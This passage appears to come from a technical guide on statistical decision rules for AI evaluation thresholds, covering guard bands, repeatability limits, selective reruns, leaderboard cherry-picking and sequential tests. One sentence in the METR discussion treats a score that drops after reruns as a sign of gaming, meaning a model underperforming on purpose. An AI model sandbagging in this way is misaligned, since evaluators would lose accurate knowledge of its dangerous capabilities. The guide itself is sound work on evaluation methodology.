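A fixed margin requires no statistics, so a developer can publish it and anyone can check whether the evaluator followed it. It also leaves the evaluator little to adjust after seeing the result. An evaluator who uses a confidence interval has to choose a formula, a confidence level and a correction for items that share a source, and each choice can change whether a close result falls inside the band.

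### How much protection 3 points give

The drawback is that a 3-point margin corresponds to different confidence levels on different tests. The table shows this for a boundary of 80%. Each confidence level is the one at which an interval trigger would rerun roughly the same scores as the margin.

| Items | 3 points in standard errors | Confidence level | Chance that a model just below 80% scores above the band | Margin needed for 95% |
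|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 40% | 31% | 11.1 points |
| 200 | 1.1 | 71% | 12% | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 98% | under 1% | 2.5 points |

On 50 items, almost a third of models just below the boundary would pass without a rerun. The same rule is too cautious on 10,000 items, where the evaluator would have to rerun a score of 82% even though it is five standard errors above the boundary.

The confidence a fixed margin gives also depends on where the boundary is. On 200 items, a 3-point margin gives 60% confidence at a boundary of 50% and 95% confidence at a boundary of 95%, because scores vary less near the top of the scale.

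One margin therefore can't be right for tests with different sizes and boundaries. But if a developer uses the same test with the same boundary for every release, the standard error at the boundary stays the same. The evaluator can then work out the right margin once and publish it as a number of points, which keeps the rule simple.

### Guard bands

Laboratories that test physical products have long worked out margins in this way. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) distinguishes the tolerance limit, which the product's true value must meet, from the acceptance limit, which its measured value must meet. The gap between the two limits is called the guard band.

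Laboratories often set the guard band equal to the expanded uncertainty U, which is twice the standard error. An accepted product then has at most a 2.3% chance of being outside the tolerance, if errors follow a normal distribution and the laboratory knew little about the product beforehand.

ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, lists the risk for several margin widths. The table's last two columns show these widths applied to the 200-item test, where the standard error at the 80% boundary is 2.83 points and U is 5.7 points.

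| Width of the guard band | Highest risk of a false pass | Width on 200 items | Correct answers needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 0 | 160 |
| 0.83 U | 5% | 4.7 points | 170 |
| U | 2.5% | 5.7 points | 172 |
| 1.5 U | 0.16% | 8.5 points | 177 |
| 3 U | under one in a million | 17.0 points | 194 |

In a dangerous-capability test, a model passes by scoring below the boundary, so the guard band lies below it too. Anthropic used 45 software problems with a boundary of 50%. The guard band (U) for that test is about 15 percentage points wide, so a model would need to solve 15 or fewer problems for a clear pass. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21, which is below the boundary but inside the guard band.

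Guard bands cause some good items to be rejected, as JCGM illustrates with a factory that makes resistors. Out of every 100 resistors, 90 meet the specification. With a guard band of a quarter of U, the factory accepts 84, of which one is faulty, and rejects 16, of which seven are good. A wider band would catch more faulty resistors but reject more good ones.

An evaluator can avoid some of that waste by rerunning results inside the band instead of rejecting them. ISO's *Statistical methods*, an international guideline on conformity testing, gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result, but one of JCGM's examples includes a second test. Laboratories screen farm animals for nandrolone, a banned steroid that also occurs naturally in some of them, with a limit of 2.00 micrograms per litre. A laboratory first measures ten samples with a concentration close to the limit and finds a standard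 deviation of 0.20. It multiplies this by 1.83 to get a guard band of 0.37, and sends any sample at 2.37 or above for confirmation. The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.645 for one-sided 95% confidence because ten measurements give only a rough estimate of the noise.

The same steps work for an AI test. Suppose a model scores near 80%, and ten runs on 200 fresh items each give a standard deviation of 3.0 points. The margin is 1.83 × 3.0, or 5.5 points. If the ten runs also differ as real runs do, such as in the time of day and the passages behind the questions, the measured noise includes sources that the standard-error formula leaves out.

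Sometimes many laboratories have to apply the same margin. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets a maximum standard uncertainty and adds 1.645 times that maximum to the legal limit. As ILAC points out, the margin is then the same for all laboratories, however precise each one is. A regulator of AI tests could likewise require a standard error of at most 2 points and set a margin of 3.3 points for everyone. At a boundary of 80%, that standard error takes at least 400 independent items. By the same calculation, a 3-point margin keeps false passes to about 5% on tests with at least 480 items.

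ILAC also warns that a result can pass with a narrow guard band and fail with a wider one, so the laboratory and its customer should agree on the width before measuring. It notes that some published limits already include a guard band. If a developer needs a true score of only 75% and set the boundary at 80% to be safe, adding a margin above 80% would allow for the same noise twice.

### When two runs disagree

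A guard band is used to compare one result with a boundary. Laboratories use a different margin, the repeatability limit, to decide whether two results from the same sample agree. The rule comes from the international standard ISO 5725-6, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2003).

If each result has a standard deviation of σ, the variance of their difference is 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. About 95% of differences are therefore smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. The standard rounds this up:

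repeatability limit = 2.8σ

When two runs of an AI model use the same items, σ includes only run-to-run noise. In the earlier example, where 26 of 200 answers changed between runs, W was 0.065, so σ is √(0.065/200), or 1.8 points, and the limit is 5.0 points, or ten items. If the second run uses fresh items, σ also includes item-sampling noise and rises to 2.9 points, which raises the limit to 8.2 points, or 16 items. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, so two runs of the same agent on that benchmark can differ by 2 to 5 points without raising suspicion.

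If the difference exceeds the limit, the standard recommends looking for a technical cause. A laboratory that needs a figure in the meantime takes two more measurements if they are cheap. It reports the mean of all four if their range is no more than 3.6σ, and the median otherwise. If measurements are expensive, it takes only one more and applies the same rule to the three results, with a limit of 3.3σ.

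Suppose the model gets 156 items right in the first run and 170 in the second. The difference is 7 points, above the limit of 5.0, so the evaluator runs the model twice more and gets 158 and 160. The range is still 7 points, above the new limit of 3.6σ, or 6.5 points, so the evaluator reports the median of 159, which is a fail. The mean of 161 would have been a pass, but only because of the run that scored 170. The evaluator should find out what was different about that run, such as a new version of the model or a more generous time limit, before relying on the median or the mean. According to the standard, when the procedure ends in a median, it may be better to abandon the data.

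Two runs can also agree with each other and still fall on opposite sides of the boundary. Scores of 156 and 162 are 6 points apart, which is within the limit. The standard requires reporting the mean, here 159, so the evaluator can't keep only the better run.

The standard covers only measurements on a continuous scale, made with a method whose σ is already known. A percentage score on 200 items is close enough to continuous, but a score on ten items is not. For results from two laboratories, the standard uses a larger σ that includes the differences between laboratories. Two teams that test the same model with different scaffolds or hardware also need the larger σ.

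### Recounts and risk-limiting audits

Elections let us directly compare a fixed margin with a check that adapts to the result. Many US states set a fixed margin for recounts. Florida requires a machine recount if the lead is 0.5% of the votes or less. If the lead is 0.25% or less, it also requires a hand recount of ballots on which the machines found too many votes or none. In Georgia, a losing candidate can request a recount if the lead is 0.5% or less.

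A fixed percentage margin makes more sense for an election than for a 200-item test. Officials count every ballot, so there is no sampling noise. Counting errors, such as misread marks and mislaid ballots, can still occur, but they tend to grow with the number of ballots. A margin of half a percent therefore gives similar protection in large and small elections, as long as the errors stay below it.

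A fixed margin leaves results outside it unchecked, even if a faulty machine has produced a large false lead. A risk-limiting audit can check any result. Officials draw paper ballots at random and examine them by hand until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot. The risk limit is the highest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome.

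Risk-limiting audits have two main versions. In a ballot-polling audit, officials just read a sample of ballots, as in an opinion poll. With two candidates, a risk limit of 5% and a lead of m (as a fraction of the votes), they need about 6/m² ballots on average if the reported result is correct. In a ballot-comparison audit, they compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it. A misread ballot changes the lead by at most two votes, so the outcome can be wrong only if the machines misread at least m/2 of the ballots. By the rule of three, an error rate that high is implausible if officials find no errors in a sample of about 3/(m/2), or 6/m, ballots.

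| Lead | Ballot polling | Ballot comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 60 |
| 2% | 15,000 | 300 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 600 |
| 0.5% | 240,000 | 1,200 |

Georgia used both a fixed margin and an audit after the 2020 presidential election. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about 14,000 votes out of five million, or 0.28%. With the formula above, a ballot-polling audit of a lead that small takes about 750,000 ballots on average, and state officials decided to count all five million by hand. The count uncovered several thousand ballots that four counties had left out, and Biden's lead fell to just under 13,000. Trump then requested a machine recount, which the 0.5% rule allowed, and the final lead was 11,779. With a lead of 10%, the fixed margin would have required no further checking, and the audit would have required a few hundred ballots.

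An AI evaluator can use the comparison method to check the grading of a test. A model with 1,700 correct answers out of 2,000 is 100 answers above an 80% boundary, so grading errors explain its pass only if at least 101 of the 1,700 accepted answers are wrong. If the evaluator checks 49 of them at random and finds no error, it is implausible at the 95% level that so many are wrong. For a model with 1,620 accepted answers, the evaluator would have to check about 215 without finding an error. This check doesn't account for noise from the choice of test items.

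### The four-fifths rule

Bias audits of hiring tools often use a fixed cutoff for the impact ratio, which is the share of one group's applicants that the tool selects divided by the share for the group with the highest rate. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (80%) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish impact ratios from a yearly audit. Its law sets no passing value, and it lets the auditor leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

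With few applicants, the ratio of two groups' selection rates often falls below 80% by chance. Suppose a tool is equally likely to select men and women, and selects half of all applicants. With 20 applicants in each group, one group's selection rate will be less than 80% of the other's in 46% of audits. With 50 in each group, this happens in about a quarter of audits, and with 200, in about 3%. It happens more often when the tool selects fewer people. If the tool selects only 10% of applicants, the ratio falls below 80% in about 45% of audits even with 200 applicants in each group.

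Large groups have the opposite problem. If a tool selects 1,000 of 2,000 men and 850 of 2,000 women, the ratio is 85%, which meets the four-fifths rule. Yet a fair tool would produce a gap that large only about twice in a million audits.

Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. In 1979 the agencies added a check for small numbers, which involves recalculating the rates as if the employer had selected one different person. In their example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and a smaller share of a much smaller group of Black applicants, so the ratio of the two rates is below 80%. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the rates would have been 20% for Black applicants and 18.7% for white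 applicants. Because a single hire could reverse the gap, the agencies considered the numbers too small for a finding of adverse impact.

A stricter version is to check whether one person could change the verdict. Suppose a tool selects 25 of 50 men and 19 of 50 women. The women's selection rate is 76% of the men's, below the 80% limit. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to exactly 80% and change the verdict, even though replacing one selected man with a woman would still leave the women's rate lower. An auditor should collect more data before treating either verdict as settled.

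The same check works for an AI test, by counting how many items would have to change to reverse the decision. With a boundary of 80%, the count is one for 23 correct answers on the 30-item AIME and four for 156 correct answers on a 200-item test. The count shows how few faulty items could have caused a wrong decision, but not how much the score could vary by chance. Four items are less than one standard error on the 200-item test but almost two on a 30-item test.

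### Tolerances in AI benchmarks

MLPerf, an industry benchmark suite, measures how fast computer systems run AI models. Vendors can gain speed through quantization, which may make a model's answers worse, so *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) also sets quality targets. Dell Technologies' *Running the MLPerf™ Inference v1.1 Benchmark on Dell EMC Systems* gives two targets for the language model BERT, which scores 90.874% at full precision. One is 99% of that score, so a faster version can lose up to 0.91 points. The other, a high-accuracy target, is 99.9%, which allows a loss of up to 0.09 points.

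Unlike a rerun margin, these tolerances set the boundary itself, so a version that scores 89.96% misses the 99% target and one that scores 89.97% meets it. A sharp limit is reasonable here because every vendor runs the same model on the same questions. The claim is about benchmark accuracy, so item-sampling noise doesn't matter.

MLPerf's review committee can also waive rule violations in a submission if together they change the measured performance by less than 2%. This margin allows for known faults of limited size and does not account for random variation.

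For measurements of speed, MLPerf chose the margin first and then calculated how much data it required. Its 2019 rules cover claims such as "the system answers 90% of requests within this time". The margin is one-twentieth of the remaining share of requests, which is 0.5 points for a 90% claim. At 99% confidence, the number of requests needed is 2.576² × p(1 − p) / margin², which gives 23,886 for a share of 90% and 262,742 for a share of 99%. By the same formula, a 3-point margin at an 80% boundary would take about 1,180 test items. A developer who wants a round margin can choose it first and then make the test large enough to justify it.

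*AdapBench* (Koch, Heisterberg and colleagues, 2026) combines a fixed band with a confidence interval. Its system tests whether a new version of a program changes how long small pieces of code take to run. It treats a change of more than 3% in either direction as relevant, a value taken from earlier research. The system reports a change only if the whole confidence interval lies outside the 3% band, and no change only if the whole interval lies inside it. A change of 7.9% was clear after 108 of 1,490 measurements, but one of 3.2% was too close to the edge of the band to settle early. When the researchers replayed the data with resampling, the verdict could flip for benchmarks with changes near 3%.

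In AdapBench, the 3% is the smallest relative change in running time that matters, and the interval accounts for noise. A developer who borrows "3%" from such a system as a rerun margin for accuracy scores would be using it for the wrong purpose. Because it applies to running time, it also doesn't measure how far an accuracy score moves by chance.

### Margins for systematic error

A fixed margin can allow for errors that a confidence interval leaves out, such as those caused by the time limit, the memory or the grader. These errors do not shrink as the test grows, although the interval does. For example, after its experiments with resource limits, Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

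If an evaluator knows that differences in setup can shift a score by up to s points in either direction, a safe margin is

margin = s + 1.645 × standard error

The first term covers the worst possible shift, and the second keeps the remaining chance of a wrong decision to about 5%. The table assumes a shift of up to 2 points and a boundary of 80%.

| Items | Allowance for chance | Margin with the shift included |
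|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.7 points | 6.7 points |
| 1,000 | 2.1 points | 4.1 points |
| 5,000 | 0.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 2.7 points |

On the larger tests, most of the margin comes from the shift, so a fixed 3 points is close to correct whether the test has 5,000 items or 10,000. An interval alone would do much worse because it allows only for chance. Suppose a model's true score is 79% and a generous setup raises its expected score to 81%. On 5,000 items, an evaluator using only the interval would give the model a clear pass in more than half of all runs. With a 3-point margin, that would happen in well below 0.1% of runs.

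The value of s has to come from evidence, such as runs of one model under several plausible setups. If the shift in those runs is always in the same direction and of a similar size, the evaluator should correct the score instead of widening the margin. If a score falls inside the band only because of the allowance for setup, the evaluator should change or audit the setup instead of rerunning the test under the same conditions.

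## What happens to error rates when only some results are rerun?

A developer who wants to release a model has little reason to question a pass, so they are more likely to rerun a failure. Each rerun gives the failed model another chance to pass, but passes that were due to luck remain uncorrected.

### Rerunning only the failures

A model with a true score of 78% should fail a test with a boundary of 80%. On a single 200-item test, it passes by chance if it gets at least 160 items right, which has a probability of 0.2786. Suppose the developer reruns every failure on 200 fresh items and stops at the first pass. The model then fails only if every run fails, so its chance of passing within k runs is

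1 − (1 − 0.2786)ᵏ

The chance of passing at least once is then 28% with one run, 48% with two, 62% with three and 96% with ten. Even a model with a true score of 74%, which passes a single run only 3% of the time, passes at least once about a quarter of the time if it has ten attempts.

Rerunning failures helps good models but makes a pass weaker evidence. A model with a true score of 82% fails a single run 20% of the time, but fails two in a row only 4% of the time. If half of all submitted models have a true score of 78% and half have 82%, then 26% of passes are false after a single run. If each failing model gets up to two reruns, 39% of passes are false.

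The reported score is also biased upward. The highest of three independent scores averages 0.85 standard errors above the true score, or 2.5 points on this test. A developer who runs the test three times and reports the highest score would therefore report 80.5% on average for a model whose true score is 78%.

### Rules for combining runs

The table compares rules for three complete runs of the 200-item test. In the last column, the model answers the same 200 items in each run, and the run-to-run noise is the same as in the earlier example (W = 0.065).

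| What counts | 78% model passes, fresh items | 82% model fails, fresh items | 78% model passes, same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last run only | 28% | 20% | 28% |
| Best run | 62% | under 1% | 47% |
| Majority of runs | 19% | 11% | 25% |
| All answers pooled | 13% | 9% | 23% |
| Worst run | 2% | 49% | 11% |

With fresh items, the probability that at least two of the three runs pass is the probability that exactly two pass plus the probability that all three do: 3 × 0.2786² × 0.7214 + 0.2786³ = 0.19. If the worst run counts, all three must pass, which has a probability of 0.2786³, or 0.02.

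With pooling, the model needs 480 correct answers out of 600. It gets 468 on average, with a standard deviation of √(600 × 0.78 × 0.22), or 10.1 answers. The boundary is therefore about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, compared with 0.7 on a single test. Under the binomial distribution, the model has a 13% chance of reaching it.

Reusing the same items makes the runs' scores correlated. The best-run rule produces fewer false passes as a result, since a model that fails on a hard selection of items will probably fail on it again. But majority voting and pooling also correct fewer errors. Even if the evaluator pooled an unlimited number of runs on the same 200 items, the 78% model would still pass about 19% of the time.

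Pooling is the right choice for most release gates because it gives the most precise estimate of the model's average score. When the reruns use fresh items, the pooled score estimates generalized accuracy, whereas reruns on the same items mainly improve the estimate of benchmark accuracy. A majority vote supports the weaker claim that a typical run would pass. Because the vote ignores how far each run is from the boundary, scores of 159, 159 and 170 fail by majority even though the pooled score is 81.3%. The worst-run rule suits a claim that the model meets the requirement every time, and the best-run rule shows only that the model can reach the boundary at least once.

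Counting only the last run discards earlier data, so it makes sense mainly when something invalidated the first run. This method is unbiased only if the decision to replace a run does not depend on its score. A developer who replaces only failures gives the model another chance to pass.

Pooling does not remove this bias either. If the developer accepts every pass but reruns every failure on 200 fresh items and pools the two runs, the 78% model passes about 33% of the time, more often than with no rerun. If the evaluator instead reruns every score from 149 to 171, the 95% band around the boundary, and pools the answers, the model passes about 18% of the time. The evaluator should also fix the number of reruns in advance, because checking the pooled score after each rerun and stopping at a pass creates a similar bias unless the decision rule accounts for the repeated checks.

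### When the best attempt is the right measure

An attacker trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack can usually try again after a failure. A claim about what attackers could achieve therefore depends on the chance of at least one success in as many attempts as they can make. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 63%.

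A safety test with no successful attacks is therefore less reassuring than it looks. After 59 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be just under 5%, and at that rate an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 92% of the time.

METR gives a similar reason for testing models under favourable conditions. In its 2024 guidelines on elicitation (getting a model to show its full capabilities), METR warned that users of a widely available model may try many approaches. If an evaluator has several versions of a model or its scaffold, METR recommends using whichever performs best.

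Counting the best attempt makes a dangerous-capability test harder to pass. A developer who runs the test three times and reports the lowest score makes the same selection error as one who reports the highest score on a release gate.

Evaluators should also distinguish the best complete run from the best attempt on each task. DeepSWE-preview averages 34% on SWE-bench, and the best of five complete runs would typically score only about two points higher, but the model would solve 53% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. The 53% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can retry each task separately and recognise a success, for example because a stolen password works. It overstates the danger if the attacker cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

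### "Testing into compliance"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses selective retesting by drug manufacturers in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), a non-binding guidance for chemical tests of drugs. FDA inspectors had found firms that repeated a test until a batch passed, then disregarded the failing results without scientific justification. The agency calls this "testing into compliance" and considers it unscientific. The issue had already come up in a 1993 court case against Barr Laboratories, according to Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *FDA's new guidance for industry* (2007).

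The FDA wants a laboratory to look for an error before it retests, ideally while the original test preparations still exist. If the laboratory clearly identifies an error, the retest result replaces the original, but the laboratory keeps the original data and records an explanation. If it finds no error, it has no scientific basis for discarding the failing result, and must report and consider all results, both passing and failing.

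The laboratory should also set the maximum number of retests in advance, in a written procedure, and not change it in response to the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the maximum number of retests, the manufacturer must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

The FDA also rejects averaging a failing result with its retests, which may seem to conflict with the case for pooling. It objects because an average can hide differences among the results. In its example, a drug must contain 90% to 110% of the stated amount. A first result of 89% followed by retests of 90% and 91% averages 90%, and so do results of 80%, 85% and 105%. The first set tends to confirm that the drug is too weak, while the second suggests that the measurements are unreliable.

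The FDA accepts averaging if the test method specifies it from the start and limits how much the individual results may vary. An AI evaluator can follow the same principle by deciding to pool the runs before seeing any scores, and by reporting each run separately. However, the FDA expects every application of an official drug test to meet the specification, while an AI release threshold usually applies to the model's average score, so a single run below it does not contradict a pass as a single failed drug test would.

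A batch that fails its first test is not always rejected. The FDA guidance describes a result of 89.5% followed by seven retests close to 99%, with no evidence of a laboratory error or manufacturing problem. After a thorough investigation, the firm might conclude that the first result did not reflect the batch's quality. The guidance also advises caution about results that are low but within the specification, so a narrow pass deserves scrutiny as well.

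### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Selection can also happen between versions of a model. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined a practice that let developers test several private variants and publish the score of only the one they released.

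The researchers collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They identified 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, shortly before Llama 4's release, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

How much choosing the best variant raises a score depends on whether the variants really differ. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is about 6.3 points. For 50 identical variants, Singh and colleagues calculate an average gain of 17.7 points, but their formula gives an upper limit. If errors are normally distributed, the exact figure is about 14 points, equivalent to winning 52% of votes against an equally good model. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, reports a gain of about 11 points from its own simulation in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard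 Illusion' Writeup*.

The study's larger estimates partly reflect real differences between variants. Its main text reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, although a summary in the same version still gives about 100 points from testing ten. For a gain of 50 points, the variants' scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points, roughly four times the noise from 3,000 votes. Most of the gain therefore comes from the researchers' assumption about how much the variants differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the leaderboard, argues that finding a better variant is a legitimate use of a benchmark and that only the gain from noise is a bias.

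Selective publication is still harmful, even though this distinction is correct. A developer with many variants gets more chances to find one that suits the leaderboard's users, so its published score is a poor guide to how its typical model performs. Simon Willison, who writes a blog on software and AI, objected that Arena's first reply did not address cherry-picking, and said the unpublished scores would have been useful.

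Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and the gap is indeed unremarkable, because identical models with intervals this wide would differ by at least 17 points about one time in four. But a developer that submitted two copies and published only the higher score would gain about 6 points on average from this noise.

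Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting private variants, for example to three at a time. LMArena chose instead to collect fresh votes after a model's release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several variants privately, but treats a released model's score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. Scoring the model on the new votes alone can remove the bias from noise, because those votes played no part in choosing the variant. Adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would still leave about three-fifths of the bias. A developer that picks the best of several versions on a 200-item test should likewise score the winner on fresh items alone.

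### Reruns after technical failures

A server crash or a missing file can make a model fail a task for reasons unrelated to its ability. METR calls such failures "spurious" and lets the evaluator fix the problem and rerun the task. Its examples include truncated instructions, incorrect automatic scoring and a time limit set too low by mistake. Failures with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, remain in the score. METR describes these recommendations as informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

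METR's rule is deliberately one-sided because METR wants to avoid underestimating a dangerous capability. It treats a score that drops significantly after exclusions and reruns as evidence of gaming. It allows reruns of suspicious successes only if the code has a clear bug that changes the task, or if people who repeat the task find it significantly easier than before. This caution reduces false passes in a dangerous-capability test, but the same rule would make them more likely on a release gate.

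Suppose a grader marks 156 of a model's 200 answers correct, but six of those are wrong and six of the answers it rejected are right. Correcting all twelve errors leaves the score at 156. An evaluator who checks only the failures finds six errors and raises the score to 162, which is above the passing threshold. To avoid this, the evaluator should check passes the same way as failures, preferably without seeing the grades.

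Automatic retries can introduce a similar bias. UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, part of its evaluation software documentation, warns that retries can favour the kinds of item that trigger a bug in the agent. Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of task 40% of the time, fails 30% and crashes 30%. If the software retries every crash until the agent finishes, the success rate rises to 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%. The right figure is 57% if the evaluator's server caused the crashes, but 40% if the agent's own code caused them and users would experience them too.

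The evaluator needs a written list of the failures that justify a rerun, each with evidence that can be checked in the logs. A container that never started or a server error from the model provider could qualify, but running out of the normal time limit should not. Whether some failures qualify depends on the purpose of the test. METR counts refusals on ethical grounds as spurious because a little training might remove them, but when a test decides whether to release a model, a refusal is part of the behaviour that users will get.

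For each qualifying failure, the evaluator reruns the item under the original conditions, with a fixed limit on retries, and counts the new result whatever it is. The report should include the original errors and the number of items rerun. It also helps to work out beforehand whether these items could change the decision. If three of the 44 failures were server crashes, the model with 156 correct answers could reach at most 159 and would still fail. With eight crashes, it would need only four successes to pass. If those items are no harder than the rest, it has about a 98% chance of getting at least four right, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether the eight crashes qualify for a rerun.

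## How can testing continue until the answer is clear?

An evaluator who adds items in batches and checks the score after each batch needs a decision rule that accounts for the repeated checks. An ordinary significance test or confidence interval is unsuitable because its error rate holds only for a single check, made at a sample size chosen in advance. Statisticians have worked on rules for repeated checks since the 1940s, and some of these rules reach an answer with about half as many items as a fixed-length test.

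### What repeated looks do to an ordinary test

Suppose a model's true score is exactly 80%, and the evaluator tests at the 5% level whether it differs from 80%. Testing once gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the evaluator tests after 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 items and stops at the first significant result, the false alarm rate rises to about 14%. The rate is about 8% with two tests, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. Five tests on separate data would give a rate of 23%, but the rate here is lower because the tests share data and so tend to agree.

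*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false alarm is certain with unlimited looks. The measured score drifts around the true one and will eventually be more than 1.96 standard errors away. Half of the false alarms are on the high side, so a model just below the boundary falsely passes about 7% of the time with five looks, compared with 2.5% with one look.

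A rerun that pools its answers with the first run is also a second look. For the model with 156 correct answers out of 200, an evaluator who uses ordinary 95% limits at 200 items and again at 400 has a total error rate of 8%. Setting the limits at 2.18 standard errors instead of 1.96 at both looks brings the error rate back to 5%. This changes the cutoffs only slightly. The range of scores too close to call on the first 200 items widens from 149–171 to 148–172, and a clear pass on all 400 takes 338 correct answers instead of 336.

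### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for quality control in manufacturing. To use it, the evaluator chooses two scores, one that should clearly fail and one that should clearly pass, such as 75% and 85%. After every answer, the evaluator updates a running total that compares how well the two scores explain the answers so far.

A correct answer is 0.85/0.75, or 1.13, times as probable from an 85% model as from a 75% model. A wrong answer is 0.15/0.25, or 0.6, times as probable. Multiplying these ratios over all the answers gives the overall weight of evidence, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

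- For each correct answer, add ln(0.85/0.75) = 0.125.
- For each wrong answer, subtract 0.511, because ln(0.15/0.25) = −0.511.
- Stop with a pass if the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = +2.94, and with a fail if it reaches −2.94.

At +2.94, the answers are 19 times as probable from the 85% model as from the 75% model. Every series of answers that ends in a pass has at least this ratio, so the 75% model passes at most one nineteenth as often as the 85% model. If the 85% model passes 95% of the time, the 75% model passes no more than 5% of the time. The same argument gives a limit for false fails.

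A model can pass after as few as 24 items if it answers them all correctly, or fail after as few as six if it gets them all wrong. For a model at 85%, the total rises by an average of 0.85 × 0.125 − 0.15 × 0.511, or about 0.03, per item. The total ends at +2.94 in 95% of tests and at −2.94 in the rest, so the average final total is 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by the average rise per item gives an average test length of about 89 items. For a model at 75%, the average is about 78. A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 169 items for either model. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with these error rates needs fewer items on average at either of the two chosen scores.

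Bhardwaj applies the sequential test to AI agents, to check whether a success rate of 90% has dropped to 80%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real drop, a test with a fixed number of trials needs 109. Bhardwaj reports that the sequential test averages 52 trials if the agent is unchanged and 34 if it has got worse. The second figure looks too low, since Wald's formula gives about 54 trials in both cases. That is still about half as many as the fixed test needs.

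### When the true score lies between the two

The 5% error rates apply only to models at or below 75% and at or above 85%. Wald's approximations give these results for the models in between. The true averages are slightly higher because the total usually overshoots the stopping line.

| True score | Chance of a pass | Average number of items |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5% | 78 |
| 78% | 21% | 116 |
| 80% | 45% | 135 |
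| 82% | 73% | 128 |
| 85% | 95% | 89 |

In this middle range the test still ends, but its result is unreliable. A model at 78% passes about one time in five, and a model at 82% fails more than one time in four. Tests also take longest in this range, because the evidence from correct answers and the evidence from wrong answers nearly cancel out. For a model at 80%, a few percent of tests are still undecided after 400 items.

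The model with 156 correct answers narrowly fails this test, even though 80% is well inside its confidence interval. Its total is 156 × 0.125 − 44 × 0.511, which comes to −2.95 with unrounded weights, just past the line for a fail. Both results are correct because the test compares 75% with 85%. The answers are 19 times as probable from a 75% model as from an 85% model, but they are weak evidence against a true score of 80%.

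An evaluator who cares about smaller differences can move the two scores closer together. Separating 79% from 81% with the same error rates takes about 2,100 items on average for a model at 81%, compared with about 4,300 in a test of fixed length. The evaluator should therefore choose the two scores so that any model between them could acceptably be classified either way.

### A few planned looks

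Checking after every item is awkward if the evaluator runs hundreds of items in parallel or needs people to grade them. In a group-sequential design, the evaluator plans a few checks and uses a stricter limit at each one than a single test would need, which keeps the total error rate at 5%. Drug trials have long used such designs.

The two best-known versions divide the allowance for error differently. Stuart Pocock's limits (1977) are the same number of standard errors at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's limits (1979) are very strict early on and close to the ordinary limit at the end. The table shows how far a score must be from an 80% boundary, in points, to stop the test.

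| Items so far | Ordinary 95% limit | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 12.9 |
| 400 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| 600 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 800 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

Applying the ordinary limit at all five looks produces the 14% error rate. Pocock's limits stop more tests early, but the longest possible test must be about 23% longer than a fixed test with the same power. With O'Brien and Fleming's limits, it must be only about 3% longer. A score of 156 out of 200 is 2 points from the boundary, so the evaluator would continue under any of these rules.

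The guarantee covers only the planned looks. If an evaluator reaches 1,000 items without a result and then adds 200 more because the score was almost far enough from the boundary, they are taking a sixth look that the limits don't account for.

### Intervals that allow a look after every item

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals for the true score, one computed after each test item. With a 95% confidence sequence, the chance that even one of these intervals misses the true score is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check the results as often as convenient, stop for any reason, and extend the test without having planned to.

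Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a simple version for experiments that test explanations of a model's inner workings. The formula applies to any average of independent scores between 0 and 1. After n items, the interval extends to either side of the measured score by

√( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) ), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

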